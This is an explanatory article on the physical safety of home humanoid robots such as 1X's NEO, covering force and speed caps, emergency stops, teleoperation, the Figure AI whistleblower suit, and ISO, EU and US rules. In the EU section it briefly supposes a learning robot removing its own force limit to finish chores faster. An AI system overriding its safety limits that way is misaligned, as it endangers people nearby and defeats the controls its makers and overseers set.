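A household robot can hurt someone by walking into them, trapping their hand, spilling hot oil on them or falling on them. In October 2025 the American company 1X began taking pre-orders for NEO, a humanoid robot for homes. Fortune (2025) reports that it costs $20,000, or $499 a month. Some of NEO's protections are in software, and others are built into its body, where they are much harder to remove.

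### Light bodies and motors that give way

The simplest protection is to make the robot light. According to heise online's *1X shows humanoid robot Neo for domestic use*, NEO weighs about 30 kg and the smaller G1, from the Chinese company Unitree, weighs 35 kg, while Figure AI's industrial robot, Figure 02, weighs 70 kg. A light body isn't strictly a limiter, because it doesn't hold back a capability the robot already has. But it serves a similar purpose, and a software update can't undo it.

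Many robot joints use a small, fast motor with gears that multiply its turning force. The gears also make the joint hard to push back, because the motor's resistance to a change of speed, as felt at the joint, grows with the square of the gear ratio. At a ratio of 100 to 1, the motor's spinning part is 10,000 times harder to get moving by pushing on the joint than it would be without gears. If such an arm pins a person against a wall, they may be unable to push it away.

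The motors in 1X's NEO pull on tendons. 1X claims they are the most powerful in the world for their size, according to The Robot Report. A stronger motor needs less gearing. The company says the joints have low inertia and give way when pushed.

Software can also cap the force. The robot estimates how hard a joint is pushing, for instance from the current its motor draws, and cuts the power when the estimate exceeds a set limit. The cap can react only after contact. If it took a twentieth of a second, a robot walking at 1.4 metres per second would travel another 7 cm, and a hand moving at 8 metres per second would travel 40 cm. The robot therefore also needs a speed cap, which works before it touches anyone.

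### The energy of an impact

A moving object's kinetic energy is half its mass times its speed squared. 1X's product page for its NEO robot lists a weight of 66 pounds (30 kg) and a walking speed of 1.4 metres per second. At that speed NEO has ½ × 30 × 1.4², or about 29 joules, as much as a 3 kg weight after falling one metre. Halving the speed cuts the energy to a quarter, about 7 joules, while halving the robot's mass would only halve it.

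The same page lists a top running speed of 6.2 metres per second. At that speed NEO would have about 577 joules of kinetic energy, nearly 20 times as much as when walking. Figure 02 is more than twice as heavy, but at NEO's walking pace it would have about 69 joules. If firmware is all that keeps a light robot from running indoors, changing that setting could undo most of the benefit of its light body.

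The arms need their own limit. 1X gives NEO's hand speed as 8 metres per second. If the moving part of the arm weighs 1 kg, it would have 32 joules of kinetic energy at that speed, slightly more than the whole robot has when walking.

How badly an impact hurts also depends on how abruptly the robot stops. The average force is the energy divided by the stopping distance, so absorbing 29 joules takes about 2,900 newtons over 1 cm and about 590 over 5 cm. NEO's soft polymer covering increases that distance, but it won't help someone hit by a mug in the robot's hand.

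### Why a stop button can make a walking robot fall

On a factory arm, an emergency stop usually cuts the motors' power while brakes hold the joints in place. A two-legged robot has to keep adjusting its balance, so it may fall over if it loses power.

NEO is 168 cm tall. A fall that lowered its centre of mass by 80 cm would release about 235 joules, eight times its kinetic energy at walking pace. Only some of that energy would reach a person underneath, but people are most likely to press a stop button when someone is close to the robot.

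A walking robot would stop more safely if it crouched or sat down before its power went off. But crouching requires working sensors and balance software, and a fault in those may be why somebody pressed the stop button. Stopping only the arms would keep the robot upright, but many walking robots also move their arms to balance. A robot with a wide wheeled base avoids most of these problems, though it can't climb stairs.

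The safety features that 1X lists in NEO's specifications include a soft body, covered joints and low-inertia motors, but no stop control. NEO may well have one, but buyers also need to know whether using it makes the robot sit down or collapse.

### 1X's figures and the independent trial

1X says NEO scores below 250 on the Head Injury Criterion (HIC), a measure from car crash tests. To calculate it, engineers take the head's average acceleration over a short interval, in multiples of gravity, raise it to the power of 2.5 and multiply by the interval's length in seconds. The score is the highest result for any interval in the impact. A head that accelerates at about 49 times gravity for 15 milliseconds scores roughly 250. American crash rules allow scores up to 700 for a dummy the size of an average man and 390 for one the size of a one-year-old.

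A score below 250 is therefore reassuring, but 1X doesn't say what speed the test used, which part of the robot struck the head, or whether the head was an adult's or a child's. A blow from a running robot could score far higher than one from a walking robot. The HIC also doesn't cover crushed fingers, burns or cuts.

1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) describe the published specifications as "no more than a general illustration" and not a warranty. Separate terms apply when a customer buys the robot, and those could promise more.

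In the best-known independent trial, Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tested NEO on chores rather than impacts. The robot took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing. It nearly fell while closing a dishwasher, according to SMARTmania's Czech article *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*. It also failed to crack a walnut, Notebookcheck reports. That failure suggests a weak grip but doesn't show how hard the arm can hit. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled NEO throughout, so the trial also couldn't show how safely it behaves on its own.

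### Forbidden tasks and remote operators

1X also restricts what NEO may handle. Its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, says the robot can't pick up very heavy, hot or sharp things, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. SMARTmania reports that cooking will be completely blocked at first.

The weight rule should be the easiest to enforce, because the robot can detect a load through its motors. A heat rule is harder to enforce. 1X's product page lists cameras, microphones and motion sensors, and an ordinary camera can't tell a hot pan from a cold one. Blocking all cooking is cruder but more dependable, because the robot doesn't have to determine whether each pan is hot.

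The owner can schedule a 1X employee to control NEO remotely for chores it hasn't learned. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that the operator sees and hears through the robot, and that NEO probably can't handle tasks longer than about 30 seconds on its own. SMARTmania adds that the owner must approve the operator's access by voice or phone, and can mark rooms the robot may not enter. Lights around the robot's ears change colour while the operator is connected. 1X also promises to blur people in the operator's view.

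An operator controlling the robot through a VR headset can recognise a steaming kettle that the robot's software might miss. But Road to VR points out that ordinary headsets don't let the operator feel whether a surface is soft or hard, so the operator might grip someone's arm too tightly without noticing. The limits on speed and force therefore need to stay on while a person is in control.

Owners can also control NEO remotely with a phone and a headset. If 1X doesn't apply the task bans to these sessions, an owner could bypass them without tampering with the robot.

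NEO has a short track record in homes. 1X planned to start American deliveries in 2026 and expand abroad from 2027. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* rightly presents those dates as company plans, not as evidence that many households have the robot.

### Unitree's cheaper robots

Unitree launched the G1 at $16,000 in 2024 and the smaller R1 at $5,900 in 2025. BGR reports that Unitree, like 1X, tells customers most tasks will need remote control while the robots learn.

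Unitree warns on its G1 page that the robot is very powerful, and asks users to keep a safe distance and not to make dangerous modifications. These requests don't limit what the robot can do. Keeping a safe distance is difficult in a small kitchen, and impossible if the robot is handing someone a cup. The page lists a top speed of 2 metres per second, at which a 35 kg robot has 70 joules of kinetic energy. That isn't alarming for an adult who expects it, but a toddler wouldn't know to keep away.

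Outsiders may also be able to change or switch off limits that exist only in a robot's software. In September 2025, security researchers disclosed a flaw that let someone within Bluetooth range take full control of several Unitree models, including the G1. Unitree said it was fixing the problem.

### The allegations against Figure AI

A company can also drop a safety measure before it sells any robots to households. Robert Gruendel, Figure AI's former head of product safety, alleges that the company did this. Ngo (2025, *Engineer says he was fired after warning*) reports that he sued in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, two months after investors valued the company at $39 billion.

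Gruendel alleges that impact tests on the F.02 robot measured more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult skull, according to Robotics & Automation News (2025). He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door, three-quarters of an inch deep according to the article and a quarter of an inch according to other reports.

The complaint says Gruendel prepared a safety plan for prospective investors and that Figure gutted it the month the funding round closed. Newsio's *Figure AI sued by whistleblower* (2025) reports that Figure dismissed him in September, days after what his lawyers call his "most direct and documented safety complaints". Figure denies the allegations and says it dismissed him for poor performance.

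The suit is about why Figure dismissed the plaintiff, so it could end in a verdict or settlement without establishing how hard the robot hits. The test data would be much better evidence than either side's description of it. Even if the measurements are as he says, they came from a model that Figure used in industry, and Figure's later household robots may differ.

Market Business News reports that BMW added safety barriers and partitions at a factory where the Figure 02 robot worked in 2025. A family can't fence off a robot that is meant to tidy the living room, so the robot's own limits matter more at home. In September 2026, Figure said its robots had completed 56% of household trials in 30 unfamiliar homes. That completion rate doesn't distinguish harmless failures, such as leaving a towel unfolded, from dangerous ones, such as knocking someone over.

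### Safety standards for robots that balance

The main international standard for household robots is ISO 13482, from 2014. ISO has been preparing a new edition that covers service robots in homes and businesses and bases its requirements on the conditions of physical contact with people. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reports that the new edition was still in the final stage of approval in September 2026.

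Existing standards deal poorly with robots that have to balance. IEEE (2025), the engineers' professional association, says most standards assume that a robot is fixed in place or can stand without effort. Robotics 24/7's *Rethinking robotic safety* adds that neither the rules for factory arms nor those for driverless trucks fit falls and attempts to recover balance.

A separate standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover robots that need active control to stay upright. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade group A3, expects publication around May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it.

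ISO's draft won't directly solve the problem for homes, because it covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It refers readers to ISO 13482 for other settings. It also leaves out robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. A robot like NEO, which walks around a home and sometimes has a remote operator, would fall outside the draft. The work on safe falls could still help makers of home robots, who are free to adopt it voluntarily.

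### The EU Machinery Regulation

Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaces the EU's Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Le Fil Robotique reports that the postponement of the AI Act's high-risk duties doesn't delay this change. The machinery rules will therefore apply about a year and a half before those duties reach AI in regulated products.

It isn't certain that the regulation covers every home robot. It excludes household appliances for domestic use if the EU's electrical or radio equipment laws cover them, and a maker might argue that a laundry-folding robot is such an appliance. But the EU accepted ISO 13482 as a way to show compliance with the old directive, which suggests that robots of this kind count as machines. A robot outside the regulation would still have to meet other product-safety laws.

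The regulation requires the machines it covers to protect safety-critical software and data adequately against accidental or intentional corruption. Signed firmware is one way to do this. Unlike the one in the Cyber Resilience Act, this requirement isn't limited to changes the user hasn't authorised, so it should also cover an owner's attempt to remove a speed cap. The machine must also collect evidence of changes to its safety software, whether legitimate or not. If an owner removed a cap and restored it after an accident, that evidence could include both changes.

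Machines whose behaviour changes through learning are subject to extra rules. They must not act beyond their defined task and movement space. The maker must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operator may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. Under these rules, NEO could learn a better way to load a dishwasher, but it could not remove its force limit to finish chores faster.

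If machine learning itself performs a safety function, an independent body must assess that system before sale. A robot that learns chores but has a fixed speed cap could avoid this assessment, so makers have a good reason to keep their most important limiters simple.

The regulation also requires an emergency stop on most machines, and the stop must not create additional risks. A humanoid that collapses onto the person beside it when stopped would have trouble meeting that requirement. A maker that follows an officially recognised standard is normally presumed to comply. Until such a standard covers falling, makers of walking robots will have to show in other ways that their stop is safe.

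A business that substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties for it. This applies even if the business doesn't resell the machine, whereas the Product Liability Directive treats a modifier as the manufacturer only if they supply the product to someone. A repairer who raised a robot's top speed for a customer could therefore become its manufacturer for safety purposes. But a change is substantial only if the original manufacturer didn't plan it, it increases the risk, and it requires certain new protective measures. The regulation exempts private owners who modify a machine for their own use, even if their change is just as dangerous.

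### What the United States requires

A company can sell a home robot in the United States without federal safety approval. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) can set mandatory standards and seek recalls, but by law it must rely on voluntary standards when they reduce the risk adequately and most companies are likely to follow them. A company generally must tell the agency within 24 hours of getting information that suggests one of its products has a defect that could create a substantial hazard.

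Some in the industry want standards to remain voluntary. Le Fil Robotique reports that Peggy Johnson, chief executive of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, has urged American policymakers to favour industry-led standards over binding rules. It also notes that the company has commercial interests in the debate. Voluntary standards can be adapted to new designs faster than legislation can, but the standard for balancing robots isn't due until 2028, and companies are already taking household orders.

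Companies must report defects in products they have put on the market, but not in prototypes that never leave the company, no matter how hard those prototypes hit in tests. The public may learn of such test results only if an employee discloses them.
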